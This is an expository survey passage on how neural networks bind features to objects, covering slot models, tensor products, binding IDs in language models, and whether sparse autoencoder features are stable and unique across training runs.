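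In flat scenes with four objects, the recovered positions had a correlation of 0.98 with the true ones, and the score was 0.94 when colour, size and rotation were added. A network with a fixed vector scored 0.21 and 0.27 on the same tests. As in the test with coloured balls, it did far better (0.98 and 0.90) when a visible mark gave each object's place in the order, so its low scores were not due to a weak network. However, all the scenes were synthetic, and it is hard to obtain pairs of ordinary photographs that differ by a single controlled change.

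### Fixed roles inside interchangeable slots

The linear map $p$ gives each slot a few entries with fixed roles, so the resulting code combines two formats. The slots can change order from one input to the next, but the colour entry has the same position within every slot. *Neural Systematic Binder* (Singh, Kim and Ahn, 2022) builds this structure into the slots themselves and learns it without pairs or labels.

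The model divides every slot into blocks of several numbers each, with the aim that each block represents one property, such as colour or shape. In each round, the slots compete for patches as in Slot Attention. The model then cuts each slot's average into segments, one per block, and updates each block from its own segment, using a small network that is specific to that block position and shared across slots. No block receives another block's segment in this step.

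The model then limits what a block can represent. Each block position has a memory of learned prototype vectors, and the model replaces the block's content with a weighted average of them. With only two prototypes, a block's content would always lie on the line between them, so it could hardly encode both colour and shape. With more prototypes it could hold more, so the memory encourages blocks to take separate roles but doesn't guarantee it. As with an unsupervised VAE, someone still has to find out which block represents what.

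Singh and colleagues report that their blocks separate properties much better than earlier slot models do, including in scenes with complex textures. They also generate new scenes by recombining blocks. In the picture of the red circle and the blue square, swapping the two colour blocks should give a blue circle and a red square. The swap is possible because colour has the same format in both slots, which a fixed vector does not ensure.

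A decoder that works with individual blocks needs information about each block's role and the object it belongs to. Singh and colleagues mark the role with a code that depends only on the block's position within its slot. To indicate the object, they use a small transformer that lets the blocks within each slot exchange information before decoding, so that a colour block also carries traces of the shape it belongs to. They do not number the slots, because the decoder would then have to learn that the numbers are meaningless. The decoder receives all the blocks as one unordered set, so without this exchange it would have red, blue, circle and square but no indication of which colour went with which shape.

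## What a set of features loses about which features belong together

Suppose one picture has a red circle and a blue square, and another has a red square and a blue circle. Both pictures have the same set of features, {red, blue, circle, square}. If the two pictures are equally likely, identifying which one the set came from takes exactly one more bit, such as the answer to "Is the circle red?" That bit is binding information, which specifies which features belong to the same object.

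The amount of information lost grows quickly with the number of objects. Six objects with six different colours and six different shapes allow $6! = 720$ pairings of colour and shape, or about 9.5 bits. Weights on the features help recover the pairing only in special cases. If the circle is much larger than the square, "red" and "circle" might both be strongly active while "blue" and "square" are weak, so someone could match them by strength. If the objects are the same size, a red circle with a blue square has the same code as a blue circle with a red square.

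### Measuring binding information

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a quantity that researchers can estimate for any representation. The paper's feature code $F$ has one entry per feature, which is 1 if the feature occurs anywhere in the scene. Its object code $O$ has one entry per possible object, where an object is a combination of features. Suppose the entries of $O$ stand for red circle, red square, blue circle and blue square, in that order. A picture of a red circle and a blue square then has the object code (1, 0, 0, 1), and a picture of a red square and a blue circle has the object code (0, 1, 1, 0), but both have the feature code (1, 1, 1, 1).

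Let $Z$ be a network's representation of the scene. The mutual information $I(O;Z)$ measures how much $Z$ reduces uncertainty about the objects. Some of that reduction comes merely from information about which features are present, so Huang and colleagues subtract it:

$$I(O;Z\mid F) = I(O;Z) - I(F;Z).$$

In the two-picture example, $F$ never varies, so $I(F;Z)$ is zero. $I(O;Z\mid F)$ is zero for an unordered set of features and the full 1 bit for a code with one slot per object.

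To estimate these quantities, the team trained probes, small classifiers that predict $O$ or $F$ from $Z$. A probe's average loss in bits can't fall below the uncertainty that remains once $Z$ is known. A weak probe therefore underestimates the information in $Z$, so the team compared several kinds.

The test pictures used 8 colours and 8 shapes, which makes 16 features and 64 possible objects. Each picture contained 18 objects drawn from 6 of the colours and 6 of the shapes. The uncertainty was 39.9 bits for the objects and 7.0 bits for the features, so even a perfect list of features would leave 32.9 bits of uncertainty about the objects.

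The network was DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer trained without labels. It cuts an image into patches and computes a vector, or token, for each patch and a summary token for the whole image. The percentages in the table are shares of 39.9 bits in the third column and 32.9 bits in the fourth.

| Tokens | Probe | Information about objects | Beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Linear | 5.7 bits (14.3%) | 0.3 bits (0.8%) |
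| Summary token | Quadratic | 17.9 bits (44.9%) | 12.5 bits (37.9%) |
| Summary token | Deep network | 19.4 bits (48.5%) | 13.9 bits (42.4%) |
| All patch tokens | Attention, then quadratic | 36.8 bits (92.2%) | 31.0 bits (94.1%) |

The linear probe recovered almost no binding information from the summary token. It can only add up evidence, so strong evidence of red and of a circle produces a high score for "red circle" even when the red belongs to a square. A quadratic probe multiplies pairs of entries, so it can also test whether the two pieces of evidence match. The deep network had nearly 50 times as many parameters as the quadratic probe but recovered only 1.5 bits more, which suggests a quadratic probe can recover most of the decodable information.

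Huang and colleagues then restricted the quadratic probe to scores of the form

$$(U_{\text{red}}\,z)\cdot(V_{\text{circle}}\,z) + b,$$

with the same $U_{\text{red}}$ for every red object and the same $V_{\text{circle}}$ for every circle. The loss rose by only 2.4 bits. Much of the binding information in the summary token therefore depends on how well a colour part of the vector matches a shape part.

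The patch tokens do much better because different objects mostly occupy different patches. The attention probe learns which patches to weight for each possible object. When that object was present, the probe almost always gave the highest weight to one of its patches. Averaging the patch tokens loses this advantage. On a similar task with seven colours and seven shapes, the summary token combined with the average of the patch tokens contained only 41.8% of the binding information beyond features.

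These measurements show what a probe can decode. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the network itself may not use the information, or may be unable to read it.

### Patches that belong to one object

An object usually covers several patches, so recovering all its features also requires information about which patches go together. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) tested for this information by training probes on pairs of patch tokens $x$ and $y$ from photographs to predict whether both patches belonged to the same object. The best probe was again quadratic, with a score of $x^\top W_1^\top W_2\,y + b$.

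The probe was right 90.2% of the time on DINOv2-Large, 84.2% on a transformer trained with image labels, 82.9% on CLIP, and only 76.3% on MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches. Always answering "different objects" would be right 72.6% of the time. All four models are vision transformers, so the architecture alone does not produce the information, and the training objective seems to matter a great deal.

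A network might get many of these pairs right just by recognising categories, since a patch of dog and a patch of chair can't belong to the same object. But a probe that assigned each patch to a category before comparing the patches did worse than the quadratic one. In a test image with three red cars, two of them identical, the middle layers distinguished the individual cars, while later layers increasingly grouped them together.

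To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues extracted the part of each token that the probe relies on and shuffled these parts among the patches of an image. They then retrained the components that divide the image into regions. The score for labelling regions by category fell from 44.1% to 39.2%, and the score for separating individual objects from 35.1% to 28.2%. The network's own training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675.

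They also tried the reverse, replacing each patch's binding part with the average over its true object. The score for individual objects rose to 37.0%, but the category score fell slightly, to 43.6%. Some improvement is unsurprising because the true outlines add information the network did not have.

The shuffling result is more informative, but the extracted part may also contain information about colour or position, in which case shuffling it would damage that information as well as binding. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a clean split between features and binding, and that they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on later tasks.

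### Tensor products of roles and fillers

Patch tokens preserve binding by keeping objects in separate vectors. A single vector can also preserve it if the code multiplies paired features together before adding up the products. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed the tensor product representation, which pairs each role with a filler. In the two-picture example, the shapes can be the roles and the colours their fillers.

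Let red be the vector (2, 1) and blue (1, 3), and let circle be (1, 1) and square (1, −1). Simply adding the four vectors gives (5, 4) for both pictures. The tensor product $f\otimes r$ is instead a grid that contains every entry of the filler $f$ multiplied by every entry of the role $r$. Adding one such grid per object gives

$$\text{red}\otimes\text{circle} + \text{blue}\otimes\text{square} = \begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\3&-3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\4&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

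for the first picture. For the second picture, with the colours exchanged, the result is

$$\text{red}\otimes\text{square} + \text{blue}\otimes\text{circle} = \begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\4&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the grid by the unbinding vector (0.5, 0.5) gives the colour of the circle, because that vector's dot product is 1 with the circle's role vector and 0 with the square's. The first grid gives $((3+1)/2,\ (4-2)/2) = (2, 1)$, which is red. The second gives (1, 3), which is blue. Adding the objects in a different order produces the same grid, yet the grid still records which colour belongs to which shape.

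Unbinding is exact as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least as many role dimensions as roles. The grid's size is the number of role dimensions times the number of filler dimensions, so it grows quickly.

Sun, Pagnucco and Song (2024), in *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products*, use this format for disentanglement. Their roles are factors of variation, such as floor colour and wall colour, and their fillers are the values of those factors. An ordinary disentangled code distinguishes a magenta floor and orange wall from an orange floor and magenta wall by giving each factor its own entry or block. The tensor product distinguishes them with role vectors that spread every factor across the whole code. Sun and colleagues suspect that separate blocks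 make learning harder and leave each factor more exposed to noise.

An exact tensor product is hard for a network to learn because a limited list of fillers yields only isolated points in the vector space. A Soft TPR is any vector within a small distance of one of these points. To learn a Soft TPR, the model encodes the image as a vector $z$, multiplies $z$ by the unbinding vectors to get an approximate filler for each role, and replaces each filler with the nearest entry in a learned list. It then builds an exact tensor product $\psi$ from these entries, and the decoder reconstructs the image from $\psi$. The loss includes $\|z-\psi\|^2$, which keeps $z$ close to $\psi$.

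This doesn't determine which role stands for floor colour, so the model also needs some supervision. Sun and colleagues train on pairs of images that differ in one known factor. One extra loss encourages the two images' fillers to differ most in that factor's role. Another trains the decoder to draw the right images after the model swaps their fillers for that role.

On a disentanglement score where 1 is perfect, Soft TPR scored 0.863 on Cars3D, against 0.664 for the best model that uses separate entries or blocks. On MPI3D it scored 0.828 against 0.475. The runner-up on MPI3D had no supervision, so a fairer comparison there is with the best model trained on pairs, which scored 0.355. On Shapes3D, Soft TPR scored 0.926, below the 0.963 of a modified VAE.

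The team also removed the design's two main properties, flexibility and spreading, on MPI3D. The score fell to 0.598 when a much stronger penalty forced $z$ to match an exact tensor product, to 0.704 when the code was less spread out, and to 0.225 with both changes. Flexibility therefore seems to matter at least as much as spreading.

All three datasets show a single main object, so these scores do not show whether Soft TPR can represent which features belong to which object when there are several. The format is also harder to inspect directly, because no single entry of $z$ stands for floor colour, and a person needs the unbinding vectors to read anything from it.

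### Binding in language models

A language model can give every word its own vector, but it still has to connect the words. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied prompts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. When asked about Bob, the model should answer "Bangkok". They proposed that the model adds a matching tag, which they call a binding ID, to the two members of each pair. The activations at the country names would then be approximately

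$$f(\text{France}) + b_0 \quad\text{and}\quad f(\text{Thailand}) + b_1,$$

and the activations at "Alice" and "Bob" would contain corresponding tags. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his.

To test this, they estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over 500 samples, then used it to swap the countries' tags. LLaMA-30B's accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.00 on questions about the first person and from 1.00 to 0.03 on questions about the second, so the model almost always gave the other person's city. Swapping the names' tags had nearly the same effect. Swapping both sets of tags restored accuracy to at least 0.97, as the theory predicts, while random vectors of the same length changed almost nothing.

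The tags also transfer between topics. In prompts with three people, tags from a task about coloured shapes gave an accuracy of 0.71 on the capitals task, compared with 0.88 for the task's own tags and 0.33 for chance. But Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task in which the model bound its entities in a different way.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) later examined longer prompts in *Mixing Mechanisms*. They tested the common view, that models retrieve an entity by its group's position in the list, against two alternatives. Suppose a prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. A second prompt says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activations at the last token of the second prompt into the model's run on the first.

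- If the activations encode a position, the model should answer "jam", because Ann is second in the new list and jam is second in the original.
- If they encode the name in the question, it should answer "ale", which Ann loves in the original.
- If they encode a pointer to the answer itself, it should answer "pie".

The models used all three mechanisms. With 20 groups, position was the main mechanism at the beginning and end of the list but explained only about 20% of the answers in the middle, where the models relied mainly on the other two. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula that combines all three. For one small model, the formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the actual output probabilities, where 1 is identical. Position alone scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 for treating every group as equally likely.

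One entity can also have several attributes. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studies such cases. In one example text, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. Berlin belongs to the second person and the second relation, so its index pair is (2, 2). Regression predicted both indices almost perfectly from a few directions in the activations at the attribute words. Plotted along the two main directions, the activations formed a grid with one cell for each pair of person and relation.

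They then moved the activation at a word like "Berlin" across the grid. The model's score for the word was highest in its own cell and fell smoothly outside it. Disturbing the activations along these directions sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect. A cell acts much like a role and the city like its filler, but the model stores each pair at a separate word instead of adding all the pairs into one vector.

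A single token can still hold information about two entities. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave the language model Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with a trait such as "patient" or "brave". From the activations at one character's description, they could decode both that character's trait and the previous character's. The two traits lie along largely separate sets of directions, which the paper calls the current-entity and prior-entity slots. These slots have fixed roles relative to the text, unlike the interchangeable slots of an image model.

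The model used the prior-entity directions to answer questions such as who came after Alice. The directions also contained the answers to direct questions, such as the name of the tall character, but for those the model went back to the tokens that described the character instead. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) similarly found that models re-read a binding from its source when they need it, instead of holding it in a lasting slot.

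This strategy fails when the wording attaches two relations to one word. Bogdan and Lindsey's example is "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", followed by a similar sentence about drinks with the names reversed. The open-weight models they tested scored near chance on such questions, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered them correctly, possibly because they have a better way of binding.

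### What sparse features can show about binding

An SAE describes one token at a time, whereas these relations usually involve several. Suppose a dictionary had latents for Feng and Steinhardt's tags. The active sets at the four important words would include

{Alice, tag 0}, {France, tag 0}, {Bob, tag 1}, {Thailand, tag 1}.

The set at "France" contains a country and a tag but does not show who lives there. A person can find out by looking for the same tag at another word. Merging the four sets loses this information, because the result, {Alice, Bob, France, Thailand, tag 0, tag 1}, would be the same if Alice lived in Thailand. A summary that lists every feature active somewhere in a passage therefore does not show which features belong together, and neither does the list of colours and shapes.

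It is uncertain whether SAEs learn such latents. Feng and Steinhardt found the tags by averaging, and Dai and colleagues found their grid by regression. Many combinations of the tags also work as tags, so the tags form a continuous space. An SAE might split this space among several latents or leave part of it in the reconstruction error.

A tag latent would also be hard to recognise, because the words that activate it could be names, countries or fruits. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) offers a way to examine such latents through the model's weights. It measures how a latent's direction changes a token's attention query in the next layer, and how strongly later tokens attend to that token. A latent can have a precise role in directing attention without matching any recognisable input or output word.

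A dictionary can also have latents for conjunctions. With "red circle" and "blue square" as single features, the two pictures have different active sets, which restores the missing bit. Ordinary SAE training encourages such latents. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes how a dictionary can learn "red triangle" in place of "red" and "triangle", with the same reconstruction loss and fewer active latents. If the two directions are at right angles and each has an activation of 1, their L1 total is 2. One latent that points halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with an activation of 1.41, so its L1 penalty is lower.

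But a conjunction latent can carry binding information only if the network's activations already contain it. If a network represents a scene by adding the directions for red, blue, circle and square, both pictures produce the same vector, and no dictionary can distinguish them. Even when the activations do contain the information, an SAE may not be able to extract it, because each latent depends on a single linear reading of the activations. Using linear probes, Huang and colleagues found only 0.3 bits of binding information in the summary token, so a dictionary trained on that token would probably not learn clean latents for coloured shapes.

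Representing conjunctions also requires many more features. Huang and colleagues' pictures need 16 latents if colours and shapes are separate, but 64 if each combination has its own. In general, $m$ properties with $v$ values each need $mv$ separate latents or $v^m$ latents for conjunctions. Nine properties with eight values each would need 72 separate latents or about 134 million for conjunctions, four times the size of Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary.

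Conjunctions of only two properties require fewer latents, 640 in the five-property case, but they don't always show which properties belong together. Suppose a picture has a small red circle, a large red square and a large blue circle. The pairs "red circle", "large red" and "large circle" are all present. Adding a large red circle creates no new pair, so the set of active latents stays the same.

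Giving each combination its own latent is also impractical for temporary facts in text. A dictionary that covers 1,000 names and 200 countries would need 200,000 latents to represent every "lives in" pair, and most pairs would be too rare in the training data to learn. With separate latents for names and countries, it needs 1,200, plus a few tags.

The other reply is to keep both the separate features and the position of each active set. The results for patch tokens suggest that this works well for images, and it needs no conjunctions. But it leaves many sets to read. A dictionary would produce 1,369 active sets for each of Li and colleagues' images, one per patch. Someone would then have to group the sets by object, using information like that in their probe, to get the one description per object that Slot Attention is designed to learn.

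## Whether retraining recovers the same features

Grouping and reading active sets reveals little about a network if the latents depend on how training started. A number called the seed determines the random weights an SAE starts training with. Suppose a researcher finds a latent for legal disclaimers and concludes that a language model has a feature for them, but another SAE trained on the same data with a different seed has no such latent. The first latent may still describe a real pattern, but it is weak evidence that the model treats disclaimers as a unit, because the second SAE reconstructs the activations equally well without it.

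Renumbering a dictionary's latents does not change the features it contains, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. A fair comparison between two runs therefore pairs up their latents first. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and usually close to 0 for unrelated ones in a high-dimensional space. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the pairing with the highest average similarity. If a latent's partner still points in a different direction, the two runs have found different features.

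### When a sparse code is unique

The rotation argument against unsupervised VAEs does not directly apply to dictionaries, because rotating a sparse code usually makes it dense. Sparse codes are unique under some conditions.

The easier case is a known dictionary $D$. Its spark is the size of the smallest linearly dependent group of directions, meaning a group in which some weighted sum, with weights that are not all zero, equals zero. If at most $k$ features are active on any input, every code is unique when

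$$\mathrm{spark}(D) > 2k.$$

To see why, suppose two codes $a$ and $a'$ give the same activations. Then $D(a-a')=0$, and $a-a'$ has at most $2k$ non-zero entries. If the codes differ, these entries pick out a linearly dependent group of at most $2k$ directions, which the condition rules out. Conversely, splitting such a group in half gives two different codes for the same vector. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, use an equivalent requirement, which they call the spark condition.

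Take three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1=(1,0),\quad d_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad d_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

No two of the three vectors are parallel, but all three add up to zero, so the spark is 3. Codes are guaranteed to be unique only if the spark is more than twice the number of active features, which holds for one active feature but not for two. For example, the codes (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1) describe the same activations, because $2d_1+d_2$ and $d_1-d_3$ are both (1.5, 0.87).

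ReLU and ordinary TopK SAEs exclude the code with −1 because they allow no negative activations. Each vector then has only one code with at most two active features. Changing a code here without changing the vector requires adding the same number to all three entries, which makes either a third feature active or an entry negative. If three features can be active, the code is no longer unique, since (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.2, 0) give the same vector.

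An SAE may find neither code. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, use this example with true values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 and an encoder that has the same directions as the decoder. Each reading is the true value minus half the sum of the other two, which gives 0.3, 0 and −0.3. After ReLU, only the first feature remains. Cui and colleagues find that the best SAE does not, in general, recover the true features. They prove that it does when the features are so rare that more than one is almost never active and no two directions have a positive dot product.

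A learned dictionary can fail the spark condition even in a large layer, because its directions are not random. If the directions in a 768-dimensional layer were random, any 768 of them would be independent, so the spark would be 769 and codes with up to 384 active features would be unique. But if a learned dictionary has latents for "blue", "square" and "blue square", and the third direction lies halfway between the other two, those three are dependent and the spark is at most 3. The whole dictionary then loses the uniqueness guarantee as soon as two features can be active.

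### Recovering the dictionary itself

SAE training has to find the directions as well as the codes, which requires varied data in addition to a large enough spark. When only one feature is active at a time, very little data is enough. For example, if there are three activation vectors, one along each true direction, any other three-latent dictionary that represents each vector with a single latent must also have a direction along each vector.

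When two features are active at a time, the points from each pair lie in a plane. Suppose red occurs with circles in some pictures and with squares in others. The red-circle plane and the red-square plane meet in a single line, which gives the direction for red. If red occurred only with circles, the data would determine the plane but not the two directions within it.

Hillar and Sommer prove the general version. If the true dictionary meets the spark condition and the data include enough samples from every possible active set, any dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data with at most $k$ active features must be the true one, apart from the order and scale of its directions. For $n$ features, $k+1$ random samples from each active set are enough, or

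$$(k+1)\binom{n}{k}$$

in total. For 16,384 features with 32 active, this is more than $10^{100}$ samples. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, relax these requirements considerably. They allow noise, and the number of distinct active sets need only grow as a power of the dictionary's size. They also show that some of the directions may be recoverable even when the spark condition fails.

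Real SAEs violate the assumptions in several ways. Nobody knows how many features are active on a token, so a limit of 32 may be too low or too high. SAE reconstructions are far from exact. Some features never occur without others; for example, every text about labradors is about dogs. Finally, the theorems describe any method that fits the data, but SAE training can stop at a suboptimal local optimum. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the many optima of this kind.

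### Training the same SAE twice

Paulo and Belrose count a latent as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both match it to the same latent in the other SAE, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. In an SAE with about 131,000 latents for one feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared between two seeds. In an SAE with 32,768 latents for Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, even though both runs used the same data in the same order. The share of latents with a counterpart grew slowly as more seeds were added, and with nine SAEs, about 35% of one run's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

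Latents without a counterpart in the other run often had good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.87 on a test of how well it separated texts that activate the latent from texts that do not. Its closest match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short character strings inside longer words. Shared latents scored higher on average, but a single run evidently misses some features that people can interpret.

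The overlap was lower for SAEs with more latents or more active latents, and it rose with longer training. Earlier studies had found more than 90% overlap on GPT-2, using smaller SAEs with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that SAEs with an L1 penalty overlap more than TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this difference for individual latents. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time. For each latent, they calculated the share of other runs that had a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The table gives their results for several kinds of SAE on the same layer.

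| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The L1 penalty produced almost no unstable latents but reconstructed the activations less accurately. JumpReLU balanced stability and accuracy better. JumpReLU with 93 active latents and TopK with 80 both explained 90.2% of the variance, but 3.8% of JumpReLU's latents were unstable, compared with 11.8% of TopK's.

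In Gerasimov and colleagues' main TopK setting, the average latent reappeared in about 75% of runs, much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 30%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder directions and used a different model and a much smaller dictionary. The 30% is therefore not a general rate for SAEs. But longer training did not eliminate instability in either study, and about 8% of latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

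### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

Stable latents matter much more to the reconstruction than unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of each kind. They made the unstable groups four times as large because unstable latents are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones). Removing the unstable latents barely affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's next-token predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. A likely reason is that training from almost any starting point moves towards a direction that greatly reduces the error.

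Stable and unstable latents also respond to different things. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatic explanations for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively.

A control experiment shows why stability is a useful check on explanations. The team repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. Very few latents were stable, yet many still received high-scoring explanations. An explanation can therefore score well even when its latent reflects nothing the network has learned.

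Unstable latents are not just noise, however. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable directions from one run lie mostly in a subspace that also contains the unstable directions from other runs. In three dimensions, one run might learn the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another learns

$$\tfrac13(2,2,-1),\quad \tfrac13(2,-1,2),\quad \tfrac13(-1,2,2).$$

Each set has three perpendicular directions, and both sets span the same space. But the highest similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 0.67, so at a threshold of 0.7 the two runs share no latents.

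The team reproduced this in an artificial setting with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 8 of them active at a time. They spread 80 features across the whole space and put the other 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Spark explains the difference, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the uniqueness condition fails as soon as two of the 20 can be active together.

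It is less clear how much of the instability in real SAEs has this cause. The unstable directions in GPT-2 spread over an effective 59–65% of the layer's dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones, so they are much less restricted than directions confined to a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence does not explain every unstable latent. Where the explanation applies, a researcher can make reliable claims about the subspace but not about any one direction in it.

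### Methods that aim for stability

One practical remedy is to train several SAEs and keep the directions that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the directions from many runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary of the usual size from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE, so a stable dictionary need not be much less accurate, although it takes several training runs to produce. The further training also moved some latents towards less stable directions, so those directions seem to have some use.

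Other methods restrict the directions during training. Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced archetypal SAEs in 2025. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) describes them as requiring each direction to lie in the convex hull of the data, meaning it must be a weighted average of real activation vectors. Fel and colleagues found that this makes dictionaries more similar across seeds. Another approach imposes an order on the latents.

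Nelson and colleagues object that a stable dictionary is not enough. They prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well and still activate different sets of latents on a fraction of the inputs. With the three directions in the plane, for example, if negative activations are allowed, one encoder can represent $d_1+d_2$ with two active latents and another can represent the same vector as $-d_3$. Comparing only the directions would miss this difference, because both encoders use the same dictionary.

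To make the codes stable as well, Nelson and colleagues use a stronger version of the spark condition, the restricted isometry property:

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2,$$

where $z$ is a sparse code and $\delta$ is a small number. If the spark is large enough, two different codes can't give exactly the same vector. This property also prevents them from giving nearly the same vector, which matters when the reconstruction has errors. Checking every combination of latents is not feasible, so the paper requires the property only for pairs of active sets that occur in the data. If two SAEs meet this requirement, have low error and see sufficiently varied combinations of features, their dictionaries and codes must nearly agree, apart from the order and sign of the latents.

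The team then made three changes to a TopK SAE. They allowed negative activations, so that one latent can replace a pair with opposite directions. They also penalized overlap between directions that are likely to be active together, and replaced the single-step encoder with one that revises its code five times. The table shows how well the active sets of two runs agreed after matching, measured as the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

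| Model | Synthetic data | Pythia 160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.519 |
| With negative activations | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.524 |
| With the overlap penalty as well | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.585 |
| With the multi-step encoder as well | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.356 |

Each SAE had 40 active latents per token, so the 0.398 for Pythia means that two ordinary TopK runs typically shared about 23 of them. Allowing negative activations raised the number shared to about 31.

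The full method was almost perfectly stable on synthetic data generated from a sparse dictionary. On real activations, it had the lowest reconstruction error of the four models, but its active sets agreed less than those of the TopK baseline, so a low error does not guarantee a stable code. Nelson and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to the difficulty of training the more flexible encoder. Real activations may also fit the assumption of a sparse dictionary less well than the synthetic data did, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

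### Dictionaries of different sizes

Retraining with a different number of latents is a harder test, because nobody knows the right number. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) define canonical units as features that are unique, complete (none are missing) and atomic (none can be divided further). They test whether larger SAEs approach such a set.

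Researchers trained eight sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If reconstruction improved, the latent had added information that the small SAE lacked. If it got worse, the latent duplicated information the small SAE already had, and the researchers could replace the old latents it resembled with the new one. They found many latents of each kind. The smaller dictionaries were thus incomplete, but the larger ones used part of their extra capacity to represent information the smaller ones already captured in a different way.

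Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". To examine this, the team trained a second SAE on the directions of the first one's latents. It broke down a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "prominent figures". This shows that the latent's direction can be described sparsely using broader ones, but not that the language model builds its representation of Einstein from those parts.

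Two theories from 2026 make different predictions about even larger dictionaries. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that the best dictionary under an L1 penalty must meet. One is that no latent can be active only when another one is. Latents for "dog" and "labrador" break this rule, because every labrador is a dog. Training can avoid the conflict by replacing "dog" with a separate latent for each breed (feature splitting) or by keeping "dog" but leaving it inactive on labradors (absorption). Either way, the general feature is missing because of the training objective, and its absence is not evidence that the network lacks a concept of dogs.

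Dorrell's argument also implies that latents keep splitting as the dictionary grows. Representing an input with one latent that points in its direction gives a lower L1 penalty than combining two latents with different directions, just as "red triangle" has a lower penalty than "red" and "triangle" together. With unlimited latents, the best dictionary can give every distinct direction in the data its own latent, so larger L1 dictionaries have no final set of features to approach.

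Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the opposite assumption, that a model's representations are exact sparse sums of a fixed set of atomic features. If the data combine these features in rich enough ways, any smaller dictionary that is also exact must use at least twice as many active features on some inputs. They also prove that a dictionary too small to hold all the atomic features still recovers the most common ones if it allows the right number of active latents. Larger dictionaries should then keep those features and add rarer ones.

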